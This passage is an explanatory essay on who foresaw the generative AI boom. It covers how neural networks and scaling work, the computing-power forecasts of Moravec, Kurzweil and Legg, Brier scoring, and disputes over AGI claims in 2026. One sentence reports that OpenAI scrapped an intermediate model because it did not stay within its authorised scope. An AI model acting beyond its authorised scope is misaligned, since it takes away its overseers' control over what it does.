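# Who Foresaw the Generative AI Boom, and What Forecasters Can Learn from the Surprise

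## The surprise, and what counts as having foreseen it

The generative AI boom is the rapid spread, since late 2022, of computer systems that converse, write essays and programs, and draw pictures on request. These systems are built on generative models, which learn the patterns in data such as text or images and produce new examples of it. Around 2010, very few people expected this within a dozen years, and most artificial intelligence specialists did not either. In *On being wrong about AI*, published in December 2023, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson asked his readers whether they had seen it coming in 2010 and, if so, what their secret was.

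The question of who foresaw the boom is imprecise, because a forecaster may have been right about the year but wrong about the technology, or right about the technology but off by half a century. Giving credit fairly requires some understanding of how the technology works and of what a well-informed person could have seen in 2010, as well as rules for scoring forecasts.

### How the systems work

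A neural network is a program made of many small units arranged in layers. Each unit multiplies the numbers from the layer below by weights, adds up the results, and passes on the total after a simple adjustment, such as turning negative totals into zero. The weights determine what the network does. LeCun, Bengio and Hinton (2015), three of the field's leading researchers, compare the weights to knobs in a review for *Nature* and say that a typical system of the time could have hundreds of millions of them.

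Training sets the network's weights automatically. The network receives, say, a photograph and outputs a score for each possible label. A formula measures how far those scores are from the right answer. A procedure called backpropagation then works backwards through the layers and computes how the error would change if each weight went up a little. Each weight moves a small step in the direction that lowers the error, and the cycle repeats with new examples. The network is judged afterwards on photographs that were not in the training data.

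Deep learning means training networks with many layers, which learn useful features from the data. LeCun and colleagues describe a network for photographs in which the first layer typically responds to edges, the next to arrangements of edges, and a later one to parts of familiar objects. Older systems needed specialists to design such features by hand for each kind of data.

A language model assigns probabilities to the next word or character in a text, so it can also write by repeatedly picking a probable word and adding it to the text. Older language models relied on counts of short word sequences. A vocabulary of *V* words allows *V*<sup>*N*</sup> sequences of length *N*, so even 10,000 words allow 10<sup>20</sup> sequences of five, and counting is useful only for sequences of a few words. A neural language model represents each word as a list of numbers. Words that play similar roles,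 such as Tuesday and Wednesday in LeCun and colleagues' example, end up with similar lists, so what the network learns about one carries over to the other. Nobody has to label the training text, because it already contains the next word.

Scaling means improving a model by using more computation, data and parameters (mostly weights) while keeping largely the same method. A small demonstration in 2010 applied the idea to reading handwritten digits. Researchers later fitted formulas, called scaling laws, to part of the improvement.

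### The field in 2010

Neural networks were already doing useful work by then. In the late 1990s, a network-based system was reading over 10% of the cheques in the United States. According to *My First Deep Learning System of 1991 + Deep Learning Timeline 1962-2013* (2013), deep networks won three handwriting competitions in 2009, the first official international contests won by deep learning. They also set a record that year on a standard speech-recognition test. But in these tasks the network only had to recognize letters or sounds that somebody else had produced, which is very different from composing an essay.

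Most researchers used other methods. LeCun and colleagues recall that by the late 1990s the machine-learning community had "largely forsaken" neural networks. A common belief was that training would get stuck in a poor local minimum, a setting of the weights that no small change can improve even though much better settings exist. This turned out to be rarely a problem with large networks, but few people were training them, so few could find out. Deep networks also did not seem to beat shallow ones, and the signal that backpropagation sends down through the layers tended to fade before it reached the bottom. Other methods, meanwhile, were doing well. On MNIST, the standard collection of handwritten digits, the trend was towards increasingly elaborate support vector machines, which separate categories by finding the boundary with the widest margin between them.

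Interest revived around 2006, when a group brought together by the Canadian Institute for Advanced Research found a way to prepare a deep network one layer at a time, without labels, before the main training. Hardware also became easier to use. Graphics cards, which are video game chips that perform many simple calculations at once, were awkward to program for anything else until the manufacturer Nvidia released a general programming language for them in 2007.

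In *Deep Big Simple Neural Nets Excel on Handwritten Digit Recognition*, Cireşan, Meier and colleagues (2010) used a graphics card to test how well plain neural networks would do if they were made bigger, without the clever methods. They stretched and rotated the 60,000 training images slightly before every pass, so a network almost never trained on the same image twice. The smallest network, with 1.34 million weights, misread 0.49% of the 10,000 test digits. The error rate fell to 0.46% with 3.26 million weights, 0.41% with 6.69 million and 0.35% with 12.11 million. The largest network beat the best published results, 0.39% and 0.40%, which both came from more complex methods.

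The largest network trained for 114.5 hours. The graphics card ran the learning steps about 40 times faster than an ordinary processor, so without it the same run would have taken about half a year, which largely explains why nobody had tried it. Cireşan and colleagues observed that computing power per euro had been growing by a factor of 100 to 1,000 per decade, and concluded that this progress "may be more important than advances in algorithms and software".

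That sentence was weaker evidence about the next twelve years than it seems in hindsight. The smallest and largest networks differed by only 14 errors in 10,000 digits. A fifth network, with 8.86 million weights in nine equal hidden layers, had a higher error rate (0.44%) than one with fewer weights, so even there, adding weights did not always help. A sensible reader in 2010 could have taken the result to mean just that computers would soon get better at reading handwritten postcodes.

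### From ImageNet to late 2026

With graphics cards, the method could handle harder tasks. In 2011 a group of networks beat human performance in a traffic-sign contest, which *Deep Learning in Neural Networks* (2014) counts as the first superhuman result in a controlled visual recognition competition. The result that changed minds came in 2012, when a deep network almost halved the error rate of the best rival approaches in the ImageNet contest, which used about a million web photographs in 1,000 categories. Computer vision researchers switched to neural networks within a few years.

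*Artificial Intelligence Then and Now*, a historian's sceptical column in Communications of the ACM, traces the later shift towards generation to a 2014 paper on generative adversarial networks, in which one network produces imitations of the training data and another learns to distinguish them from real examples. In 2017 researchers at Google proposed the transformer, a network design that trains efficiently on many processors working in parallel. OpenAI used it for a series of language models, including GPT-2 in 2019 and GPT-3 in 2020, which was far larger but otherwise much the same. In November 2022 OpenAI released ChatGPT, which let the public use such a model through a chat window. While the digit reader was trained on one desktop computer, training ChatGPT's successor GPT-4 reportedly cost more than $100 million.

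Four years on, the systems do much more than chat. GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI began to release in September 2026, scored 62.7% on ARC-AGI-3, a test in which a system must work out the goal of unfamiliar interactive environments without instructions. OpenAI followed it in November with GPT-6.2 Astra, after scrapping an intermediate version that did not stay within its authorised scope as well as the company wanted, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026). The same month, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 took first place on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, an independent scorecard, with 65 points, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic’s Claude Tops AI Rankings as OpenAI Limits Cyber Model*.

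The most striking item is a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a problem about the distribution of prime numbers that had been open since 1859. Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released the proof on 20 November 2026 and said that he had found it while working with the company's model Claude. IBTimes Australia's *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reports that two organisations that maintain Lean, a language for checking proofs by computer, certified the formal version, some 17 million lines long, within a day. The Clay Mathematics Institute, which offers $1 million for a solution, had not decided whether to pay.

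### Five claims inside one

"Foreseeing the boom" bundles together at least five claims, and a person can hold any of them without the others.

November 2022 is the natural date for the surprise, because that is when the public noticed generative AI, although anyone following the research could argue for 2020, when GPT-3 came out.

One thing to foresee was the method, large networks that learn by predicting data. In 2010 the other plausible approaches included hand-written rules, simulations of the brain, and some theoretical insight that nobody had yet had.

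The abilities are conversation, prose, pictures and working programs. A forecast of "intelligent machines" does not cover them, and whether even a more specific forecast came true can depend on details. The *Communications of the ACM* column reports that ChatGPT correctly and concisely explained the Monty Hall problem, a well-known puzzle about whether to switch doors on a game show. When a word or two was changed so that switching no longer helped, ChatGPT still advised switching in all six variants. If someone had predicted in 2010 that chatbots would solve probability puzzles, it is unclear whether that early ChatGPT would count as fulfilling the prediction.

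Forecasters also have to predict the order in which abilities arrive. After the Riemann announcement, Elon Musk declared that superintelligence had arrived. Yann LeCun replied, as quoted in NDTV's *AI's Mathematical Feat Sparks Superintelligence Debate Between Elon Musk, AI 'Godfather'* (2026), that no car could yet drive itself under all conditions, although most 17-year-olds learn to drive in about 20 hours of practice. Other users objected that driverless cars were already carrying paying passengers. Whoever was right, a forecaster who predicted every ability could still have expected AI to prove famous theorems decades after it learned to drive.

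The last element is mass use. A laboratory can have a conversational AI system that hardly anyone outside uses. ChatGPT attracted a huge public almost at once because of its price, its packaging and people's tastes as much as its neural networks.

An invented forecaster, Vera, shows how far these can come apart. Suppose she publishes the following in 2010.

| Claim | Vera's forecast | What happened | Verdict |
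|---|---|---|---|
| Date | AI becomes the biggest story in technology around the end of 2022 | ChatGPT opened in November 2022 | Right |
| Method | Programmers write out common sense as millions of rules | Networks learned from text and images | Wrong |
| Abilities | Machines cook, clean and drive, but cannot write a readable essay | Machines wrote, drew and programmed | Wrong |
| Order | Manual work first, office work later, art last of all | Essays and pictures came before the household robot | Wrong |
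| Mass use | Only factories and hospitals can afford the machines | Anyone with a web browser could try one | Wrong |

The top row, which on its own would make Vera look like a prophet, is the one most open to luck. If twelve people each name a different year between 2015 and 2026, one of them has to be right. In practice, her mistake about the method would have hurt her most. She would have spent the decade watching the wrong laboratories and learned nothing from the 2012 ImageNet result, probably the best early clue available.

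### Marking a forecast

Vera at least named a year. "Computers will talk to us one day" has no deadline, so it can never be proved wrong and deserves no credit if it comes true. A usable forecast gives the probability that something will happen by a set date, such as a 70% chance that a public chatbot will answer typed questions in fluent prose by the end of 2022. Someone must also set the criteria for resolution (deciding whether the forecast came true) in advance.

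Whether a forecast counts as correct can depend on details of how a test is run. GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% on ARC-AGI-3 with the standard software that the test's organisers use to connect any company's model. AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) reports that the same model scored 99.9% with an adapter that preserves OpenAI's reasoning state between requests. A forecast of "over 90% by the end of 2026" is therefore right or wrong depending on which connecting software is used, and few forecasters would have thought to specify that.

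Once forecasts have resolved, the Brier score measures how good the probabilities were. It is the average squared gap between each stated probability *p* and the outcome *o*, where *o* is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not:

$$\text{Brier score} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}(p_i - o_i)^2$$

Lower is better. Zero is perfect, 1 means complete certainty and complete error every time, and always saying 50% gives 0.25. Here are three invented forecasts, all supposedly from 2010:

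| Event | Probability | Outcome | Squared gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| A neural network wins the ImageNet contest by the end of 2012 | 0.20 | 1 | 0.64 |
| A public chatbot answers typed questions in fluent prose by the end of 2022 | 0.70 | 1 | 0.09 |
| Cars drive themselves under all conditions by the end of 2022 | 0.40 | 0 | 0.16 |

The squared gaps add up to 0.89, and dividing by three gives a score of about 0.30. This forecaster was on the right side of 50% on two of the three questions but still scored worse than someone who answered 50% to everything, because the ImageNet miss accounts for most of the total. If the first probability had been 40%, its squared gap would have been 0.36 and the score about 0.20.

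Squaring also gives forecasters a reason to announce the probability they believe. Suppose a forecaster believes that an event has probability *p* but announces *q*. The expected penalty is *p*(1 − *q*)² + (1 − *p*)*q*², which simplifies to (*q* − *p*)² + *p*(1 − *p*). The second term does not depend on the announcement, and the first is zero only when *q* equals *p*, so exaggerating in either direction raises the expected penalty.

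Calibration is a narrower notion. It means that stated probabilities match frequencies, so that events given a 70% chance happen about 70% of the time. Somebody who gave fluent public chatbots a 5% chance in 2010 takes a penalty of 0.90 on that question but may still be perfectly calibrated, since about one in twenty such events should happen. Checking calibration takes many forecasts, and the boom is a single episode, so it can't establish whether anyone is calibrated. Brier scores also depend on how hard the questions are. A person who forecasts sunrises will score close to zero, so comparing two forecasters' scores makes sense only when they answered the same questions.

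### Why forecasts of human-level AI need separate treatment

Many of the famous predictions were about human-level AI, or artificial general intelligence (AGI), rather than the generative AI boom. AGI means machines that match people across most or all cognitive work. These predictions are hard to score against the systems of 2026 because people disagree about whether AGI has arrived.

OpenAI said at the September launch that GPT-6 Astra meaningfully approximates AGI (Ruberry, 2026, *OpenAI begins phased rollout of GPT-6 Astra model*). Its president, Greg Brockman, said he thought "we're there", and Jensen Huang, the head of Nvidia, announced that AGI had arrived. The AGI Society pointed out that neither gave a definition or a test. Both also run companies that profit from the claim. Ethan Mollick, who writes about AI for general readers, defined AGI in One Useful Thing's *Fable 5.2 and Jagged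 AGI* as an AI as good as most human experts at most intellectual tasks that can be done with a computer. Even by this definition, which leaves out physical work and most actual jobs, his verdict on Claude Fable 5.2 was "almost". Inc. Russia reported that in November 2026 Shane Legg, a co-founder of Google DeepMind who helped to popularise the term AGI, raised his probability of its arrival by 2028 from 50% to 65%, which implies that he did not think it had already arrived.

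So a person who long ago named 2026 as the year of human-level AI is right by Huang's usage, nearly right by Mollick's and, so far, wrong by Legg's. The only fair standard is the definition the forecaster wrote down at the time, if there was one. Even a clearly correct forecast would not show that the person had foreseen the boom, because they could have expected human-level AI in the 2020s to come from a simulated brain and been as surprised as everyone else when a next-word predictor began to write sonnets.

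## Forecasts drawn from the growth of computing power

Some of the earliest dated forecasts of human-level AI came from people who tracked the price of computers. The three most important are Hans Moravec, a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon University, Ray Kurzweil, an inventor who writes books about the future, and Shane Legg of DeepMind. None of them predicted chatbots, but all three singled out the 2020s. Moravec reported that many long-time AI researchers found it more believable that human-level AI would take a few centuries.

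### From a brain to a date

The forecaster first estimates how many operations a second the human brain performs, then works out how much computing a fixed sum of money buys and how fast that amount grows. Next, the forecaster extends that growth to find the year when it reaches the brain's figure. The last step is to assume that somebody will have found the right software by then, or will find it soon afterwards.

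The first three steps are simple arithmetic. Suppose that an affordable machine performs *c* operations a second, that the brain performs *B*, and that machines at that price double in speed every *d* years. The wait in years is then

$$\text{wait} = d \times \log_2\frac{B}{c}$$

Moravec reckoned that a typical AI program in 1998 ran at about 500 MIPS (million instructions per second), so *c* is 5 × 10<sup>8</sup>. He also reported three doubling times: two years in the decades after the Second World War, 18 months in the 1980s and 12 months in the late 1990s. With three estimates of the brain that he or Kurzweil used at various times, the formula gives these years:

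| Brain's operations per second | Doubling every 12 months | Every 18 months | Every 24 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10<sup>13</sup> | 2012 | 2019 | 2027 |
| 10<sup>14</sup> | 2016 | 2024 | 2033 |
| 2 × 10<sup>16</sup> | 2023 | 2036 | 2049 |

A tenfold error in the brain estimate moves the date by only 3.3 doublings, or five years at the middle rate. The method's main appeal is that forecasters can use it without understanding the brain very well. But the earliest and latest dates in the table are 37 years apart, and a forecaster who favors the 2020s can choose from several combinations of assumptions that give a date in that decade.

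People disagreed about the fourth step. John McCarthy, one of the founders of AI and Moravec's adviser in the early 1970s, held that existing computers were fast enough. He thought the field lacked theory, and joked that it needed two Newtons and three Einsteins. If McCarthy was right, we can't use the price of computers to predict when AI will arrive.

### Moravec and the retina

In *When will computer hardware match the human brain?*, Moravec (1998) estimates the brain's computing power from the retina's. The retina detects edges and movement in about a million patches of the visual field, roughly ten times a second. Moravec's own robot-vision programs needed about 100 instructions for each such detection, so matching the retina would take about 10<sup>9</sup> instructions a second. The brain is about 100,000 times as large as the retina, so matching it should take about 10<sup>14</sup>.

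That allows each neuron only 1,000 instructions a second. Moravec conceded that this was probably too few to simulate a real neuron, which can produce 1,000 precisely timed pulses a second. But he was estimating how much computing power an efficient program would need to do the job of a group of about a thousand neurons. The weak point is his assumption that the rest of the brain resembles the retina, the only part for which he had comparable programs.

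Moravec used chess to check his estimate of the brain's computing power. Deep Blue, the IBM machine that beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, ran at the equivalent of 3 million MIPS at chess, one thirtieth of his figure for the brain. Moravec thought it plausible that Kasparov could effectively apply about one thirtieth of his brain's computing power to chess. Nobody had measured that fraction, so the check shows little more than that the estimate isn't absurd.

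His case for the fourth step was better. Computers in general became 100,000 times more powerful between 1960 and 1990, but AI researchers kept buying cheaper machines instead of faster ones, so their programs stayed at about 1 MIPS throughout. On this view, the field's poor record was weak evidence of what it could do with more power. Around 1990, the power available to AI programs began to double every year, and things that had long failed started to work. His clearest example was programs that read printed characters. At 10 MIPS, programmers designed detectors for the parts of letters by hand. Past 100 MIPS, the programs learned unusual typefaces from examples, and the best ones of 1998 learned all their skills.

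Moravec's dates moved over the years, as his *Robot Predictions Evolution* (2004) recounts. In the 1970s he put the brain at 10<sup>12</sup> operations a second and thought a project on the scale of the Apollo programme could reach that speed in about ten years, but no such project followed. By his 1988 book *Mind Children*, he had used the retina to revise the estimate to 10<sup>13</sup>, which he expected $10 million supercomputers to reach before 2010 and $1,000 home computers to reach by 2030. In the late 1990s he switched from counting neurons to comparing volumes, because brain neurons tend to be much larger than retinal ones, and the estimate rose tenfold again. Computing had also become cheaper faster than he had expected, so the date for the $1,000 machine stayed at about 2030.

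Critics sometimes attribute to Moravec a much worse forecast than he made. In *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines* (2021), Eliezer Yudkowsky, a veteran writer on the dangers of AI, has an imaginary Moravec predict strong AI in "2010 or thereabouts". Readers who checked *Mind Children* found that 2010 was the date for the supercomputer, and that Moravec expected machines to surpass people in every important way within about 50 years. In 1999 he gave 2040 as the date for a robot with human intellect.

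The hardware forecast turned out well. Grace (2015), writing for the research group AI Impacts, compared the price of computing with Moravec's 1997 curve. The curve implied about $1 for a billion operations a second, and she found about $3, which is close for an 18-year extrapolation in which prices fell by several orders of magnitude. In October 2022, the month before ChatGPT opened, Nvidia began selling a graphics card for $1,599 (around $900 in 1998 money) with a rated speed of about 8 × 10<sup>13</sup> operations a second.

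ChatGPT came from expensive training runs, not from the cheap brain-scale machines Moravec expected. He argued that nobody would tie up a rare $20 million computer to make one artificial human while millions of inexpensive human beings were available, so AI would have to wait until a machine as powerful as the brain cost about $1,000. Instead, companies spent millions of dollars, and later more than $100 million, on training a single system. Training GPT-3 took about 3 × 10<sup>23</sup> operations, or 3,640 petaflop/s-days (one petaflop/s-day is 10<sup>15</sup> operations a second for a day). A machine running at Moravec's figure for the brain would have needed about a century to do this.

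Moravec had already identified what would make the expense worthwhile. Unlike an animal, which has to learn everything for itself, a program can learn once and then be copied. He expected big computers at the factory, perhaps 1,000 times as powerful as those inside the robots, to process large training sets and condense the results into settings that could be copied to any number of machines. This is a good description of how companies build and distribute AI models now. It also removes his objection to the $20 million computer, because one expensive training run can serve millions of customers, but he doesn't seem to have connected the two ideas.

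Moravec also predicted the order in which machines would acquire human abilities. He compared computing power to a flood rising over a landscape of human skills. It had covered the lowlands of arithmetic and rote memory and had reached the foothills of chess and theorem proving. The peaks were locomotion, hand-eye coordination and social interaction. Machines did learn to prove theorems before they could do housework, as he expected. But they learned to converse long before they could do housework, the reverse of what he predicted in 1999. He expected human-sized robots with brains comparable to a lizard's to vacuum, dust, deliver packages and take out the rubbish by 2010, and robots that could chat about why there were candles on the table to arrive two generations later.

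Moravec had proposed using robots to test his fourth step. He wrote in the same year that if computing power was not enough, people would eventually find animal or human skills that robots could not manage even with enough power to match the whole brain. He estimated that a robot would need 5,000 MIPS to match a lizard and 100,000 to match a mouse. Cheap computers passed both figures years ago, yet household robots are still a disappointment. One likely reason, which a forecast based on computing power alone leaves out, is that robots had no store of experience to learn from comparable to the text people had spent decades putting on the internet.

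### Kurzweil's law

Kurzweil generalized the price curve into what he calls the law of accelerating returns. He argues that any technology that handles information becomes exponentially cheaper and more capable, and that when one way of building it reaches its limits, another replaces it, as transistors replaced vacuum tubes.

He also expected the pace to increase. In the Computer History Museum's *Ray Kurzweil Interview* (2009), he compared the mainframe he had shared as a student at MIT with the computer in a mobile phone. The phone was a million times cheaper and a thousand times more powerful, a billionfold gain in computing power per dollar, and he said that "we'll do it again in the next 25 years". That gain had taken roughly four decades, or about 17 months for each of its 30 doublings, and repeating it in 25 years would require a doubling every ten months.

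Kurzweil's estimate of the brain's computing power was much higher than Moravec's. In *The Age of Spiritual Machines* (1999), he put it at 20 million billion (2 × 10<sup>16</sup>) calculations a second and expected a $4,000 device to match it in 2019. In an interview that year for The Christian Science Monitor's *'Human' machines*, he expected a $1,000 computer to match it between 2020 and 2025, though the newspaper printed the brain's figure as 20 billion, a million times too low. In *The Singularity Is Near* (2005), he used about 10<sup>16</sup>. According to the publisher's note in his later book *The Singularity Is Nearer*, he predicted human-level machine intelligence in 2029 in both earlier books.

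The $4,000 device Kurzweil predicted did not arrive. A hostile blog post, *Kurzweils bad predictions about 2019* (2019), picked an Apple iMac Pro as the nearest equivalent. With its most powerful processors, it cost more than $10,000 and reportedly managed 11 trillion operations a second. That was about 1,800 times too slow by Kurzweil's estimate of the brain, but only nine times too slow by Moravec's. How badly the hardware forecast failed therefore depends almost entirely on a guess about how much computing neurons do. Kurzweil can't take credit for the narrower miss, because it relies on Moravec's estimate rather than his own.

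Kurzweil did better at predicting what the machines would do. According to the publisher's summary on Rizzoli Bookstore's page, *Age of Spiritual Machines* (1999) predicts relationships with "automated personalities" who will be our teachers, companions and lovers. That was an odd prediction in 1999, but by the mid-2020s many people were using chatbots as tutors and some were in love with them. He also predicted that neural networks and genetic algorithms, which breed and mutate candidate solutions to a problem, would be in wide use in 2019. He was right about neural networks but wrong about genetic algorithms.

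### Who scored Kurzweil, and how

Kurzweil is the only one of the three with a published success rate, and it varies between assessments. IEEE Spectrum's *Ray Kurzweil's Slippery Futurism* reproduces his own assessment of 108 predictions for 2009 from his 1999 book, which rated 89 "entirely correct" and 13 "essentially correct", or 94% between them. His *How My Predictions Are Faring*, published in October 2010, counts 147 predictions for 2009 in the same book, so even the number of predictions is a matter of opinion. It rates 115 entirely correct, 12 essentially correct, 17 partly correct and 3 wrong, and gives a success rate of 86%.

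Stuart Armstrong, an Oxford researcher, then asked volunteers from the online forum LessWrong to grade the 2009 predictions on a five-step scale from true to false. Readers commenting on *Assessing Kurzweil*, the post that announced the results, summarised the outcome as slightly under a third true, about a third false and the rest in between. Another reader of Kurzweil's predictions, who counted one as correct only if every part of it was basically right, put his accuracy at 10–20%, compared with over 50% under Armstrong's more forgiving standard.

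Kurzweil graded some of his own predictions using readings that were just about defensible but favoured him. He had predicted that people would commonly have personal computers embedded in clothing and jewellery, and he marked this correct because people carried phones in their pockets and pinned iPods to their blouses. He allowed himself a few extra years because his book dated its predictions by decade. He also took "there will be displays that project images onto the eye" to mean only that some such displays existed, as they did in military units.

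One of the volunteers who graded the predictions marked as false Kurzweil's prediction that intelligent roads would be in use for long-distance travel, and as true his next one, that local roads would still be mostly conventional. Kurzweil thus scored one out of two, even though the major change he expected in roads did not happen. Many of the forecasts are also likely to be right or wrong together because they rest on the same price curve, so 147 predictions give much less evidence than 147 independent ones would. Kurzweil also attached no probabilities to them, so nobody can compute a Brier score.

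*The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions* (Armstrong, Sotala and Ó hÉigeartaigh, 2014) used Kurzweil's book as one of five case studies and concluded that models beat expert judgement and that experts are generally overconfident. Kurzweil did have a model, and it was about hardware. But one commenter on *Assessing Kurzweil*, who returned to the 2019 forecasts after they had come due, found that Kurzweil had done worst on hardware and biology (he had expected carbon nanotube chips) and much better on software such as speech recognition and translation, though some of that arrived only just in time. I would not read much into one person's impression, but it suggests that his good forecasts came partly from knowing about speech and language software, not from extrapolating computing power.

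### Legg's post of December 2009

Legg published his forecast on his blog in the last days of 2009, when he was a researcher at University College London and about to help found DeepMind. He started with a graph of the speeds of the world's fastest supercomputers over 50 years, measured by LINPACK, a standard test of how fast a computer solves large systems of equations. He predicted that the trend would roughly hold for another decade, with speeds reaching about 10<sup>18</sup> operations a second by 2020.

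The fastest machine of 2020, Japan's Fugaku, reached 4.4 × 10<sup>17</sup> operations per second, and America's Frontier passed 10<sup>18</sup> in 2022. Legg's forecast of 10<sup>18</sup> by 2020 was therefore too high by a factor of a little over two, or about two years early, after a decade in which the record had grown about 250-fold. He also expected 10<sup>20</sup> before 2030, which looks unlikely. The leading machine of late 2025 reached about 1.8 × 10<sup>18</sup>, so the record would have to grow more than fifty-fold in four years. However, these figures come from the LINPACK benchmark, which requires very precise arithmetic. Neural networks can use much less precise numbers, which modern chips process many times faster.

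Unlike Kurzweil, Legg did not expect growth in computing power to be enough on its own. He concluded that computing power was probably no longer the obstacle and that the main question was whether anyone could find the right algorithms. More power would also help researchers search for those algorithms and let them use less efficient ones. He had noticed a paper in which graphics cards made training deep networks about 100 times faster, a similar gain to the one Cireşan and colleagues were about to use on handwritten digits.

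Legg looked to the brain for the algorithms. Neuroscientists had evidence that it uses a form of reinforcement learning, in which a learner adjusts its behaviour according to reward. Legg took this as a strong hint that a working AI could do the same. The hard part was the cortex, the brain's folded outer layer, which nobody understood well. He doubted that neuroscientists would soon work out how it functions, but guessed that within ten years researchers would develop "hierarchical temporal generative models" powerful enough to fill its role.

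In a 2009 post, Legg expected deep generative networks to become the core of an intelligent machine. OpenAI released GPT-2 in 2019, within his ten-year window. But he named several techniques that might produce such networks, including deep belief networks, liquid computation and slow feature analysis, and none of them became the basis of the systems that followed. He also wanted the generative model to be one component of a brain-like agent, and didn't mention training it on the world's text or having it write essays for the public.

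### How sure Legg was

By the time of his 2009 post, Legg had been predicting for ten years that roughly human-level AI would arrive in 2025. In the post he tried to be more precise: his most likely year was still 2025, the mean was 2028, and he was 90% confident that it would arrive between 2018 and 2036. Two years later he said that his forecast was unchanged and described it as log-normal, a distribution with a long tail of late dates.

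This is enough to reconstruct the whole forecast. Counting from 2010, the mode is 15 years and the mean 18. For a log-normal distribution with parameters *μ* and *σ*,

$$\text{mode} = e^{\mu-\sigma^2}, \qquad \text{mean} = e^{\mu+\sigma^2/2}$$

Dividing the second by the first gives 18/15 = *e*<sup>1.5*σ*²</sup>, so *σ*² is ln(1.2)/1.5 ≈ 0.12 and *σ* is about 0.35. The median, *e*<sup>*μ*</sup>, is about 17 years, which puts it near the start of 2027. The central 90% of the distribution runs from about 2019 to 2040.

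So the range Legg stated ended earlier than his own mode and mean imply. The fitted curve leaves 11% of the probability after 2036, whereas a central 90% range ending that year would leave 5%. His answers in a 2011 interview suggest a larger gap. Asked for the years by which human-level AI had a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of arriving, assuming no great catastrophe, he answered 2018, 2028 and 2050. With the question put this way, his middle date hardly changed, but his 90% date was about 14 years later than the 2036 given by the fitted curve.

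In the comments below the original post, Carl Shulman, a researcher who studies the long-term effects of AI, challenged Legg's confidence. He doubted that equally clever people with similar knowledge of AI and neuroscience would cluster around the same dates. If they didn't, he argued, Legg needed to explain why they were wrong before he could put 90% on an 18-year window. Legg replied that very few people followed theoretical neuroscience, cared about building general AI and also thought about exponential growth in computing. The handful he had asked gave roughly similar estimates, though he admitted this was quite likely a selection effect.

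Shulman then named Josh Tenenbaum, an MIT scientist with expertise in both fields, as someone who disagreed very strongly. "Let's hope that he's right," Legg answered, adding that Tenenbaum came from cognitive science, which Legg thought unlikely to help much. That doesn't answer the objection, because if only people who already accept the premises count, their agreement is weak evidence that the premises are true. Legg may well turn out to be right about the date, but one correct forecast can't show that 90% was the right confidence to place in a range.

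He also predicted that when human-level AI arrived, sceptics would deny it. The disputes over GPT-6 Astra in 2026 fit this prediction, but they would fit equally well if human-level AI had not arrived.

### The proto-AGI, and the date restated

In December 2011 Legg added a shorter-term forecast, saying he expected an impressive "proto-AGI" within eight years. The system would have basic vision, sound processing, control of movement and language, almost all of it learned rather than programmed, and would solve a range of simple problems, including new ones.

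At the end of 2019, separate learned systems had each of these abilities, but no well-known system combined them. The usual candidate is Gato, a single network that DeepMind presented in 2022, which could chat, describe pictures, play video games and stack blocks with a robot arm. It did not process sound, so a strict judge would not count even Gato, while a lenient one would call the forecast three years early. Some readers thought a determined team could have built such a system by 2019. Gato also came from Legg's own company, so he could help make his forecast come true in ways that Kurzweil's readers could not.

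In the 2011 interview he also described a warning sign that human-level AI was close: a machine could learn a really wide range of games from raw sights and sounds and apply its understanding of one game to another. DeepMind spent years on games, but the systems that started the boom learned from text.

In December 2025 Legg restated his forecast, this time defining his terms. He gave a 50% chance by 2028 to "minimal AGI", an artificial agent that can do the cognitive tasks most people typically do, The Decoder reported in *Deepmind co-founder Shane Legg sees 50 percent chance of "minimal AGI"*. He expected full AGI, which covers the whole range of human thought, including new scientific theories and symphonies, three to six years later. To count as minimal AGI, a system would have to pass a broad set of typical human tasks, and teams with full access to its workings would have to find no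 weak point after months of searching.

His forecast has been impressively steady, which could mean that he had a good model or that he was slow to update. The steadiness also depends partly on wording, because in 2009 he wrote only of "roughly human level" AI. If he meant the minimal version, the date has held for 16 years, and the 65% he gave in November 2026 moves it slightly closer. The date has slipped into the early 2030s if he meant the full version.

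### Did the brain matter?

Gwern Branwen, an independent writer, is the best-known defender of this group. In *The Scaling Hypothesis*, his 2020 essay on GPT-3, he wrote that in 2010 a moderate-sized conference room would have held everyone who truly believed in deep learning, and he listed Moravec and Legg among the few who had foreseen its rise. He pointed out that the network that won the 2012 ImageNet contest was trained on two gaming cards costing about $500 each. Moravec had said that AI needed this kind of affordable machine.

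When Branwen first took an interest in AI, in 2004, the argument struck him as numerology, since nobody had a general algorithm that would improve if you simply gave it more computing power. That was a reasonable objection then, though he now says he was wrong. He therefore drew up his list of people worth listening to in hindsight, and among many forecasters, somebody could have named a good date by chance.

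Branwen later judged Legg more harshly, saying in a 2023 discussion that everyone except Legg had been wrong about the prospects and timing of deep learning, and that even Legg had been wrong about important things. By Branwen's account, half of Legg's confidence came from projections of computing power and half from enthusiasm for the neuroscience of the mid-2000s. DeepMind has since abandoned most of the research inspired by that enthusiasm, and the transformer owes very little to the brain. Legg's post supports this account, though not completely. Neuroscience took up most of the space he gave to algorithms, but he had settled on 2025 about a decade before the year of reading that he said had clarified his thinking.

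Branwen's essay describes DeepMind as expecting to rebuild the brain module by module, with a separate invention for each. OpenAI, which built GPT-3, made the cruder bet that a simple network would acquire many abilities if it were large enough and had enough data.

Yudkowsky's objection applies to the dates as well as the designs. We can't work out from the brain's operations per second how much computing a quite different machine would need, and that amount changes as researchers learn more. Training GPT-3, for example, took as much computing as a brain does in about a century by Moravec's estimate, or in about six months by Kurzweil's. Neither figure would have helped anyone in 1999 predict what such a system could do, or when. Forecasters kept using the approach anyway. *Biological Anchors* describes a far more elaborate version from 2020 by the researcher Ajeya Cotra, who estimated a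 50% chance of "transformative AI" by 2052.

### Marks on the five claims

Here is how the three forecasters do on the claims that Vera mostly got wrong.

| Claim | Moravec | Kurzweil | Legg |
|---|---|---|---|
| Date | None for the boom; cheap brain-scale hardware came roughly on time | None for the boom; human-level AI in 2029 is still open | Proto-AGI by 2019 was about three years early; human-level AI is still open |
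| Method | Partly right: programs learn from examples at a central site, then spread as copies | Partly right: neural networks, but also genetic algorithms | Closest: deep generative models, but inside a copy of the brain's design |
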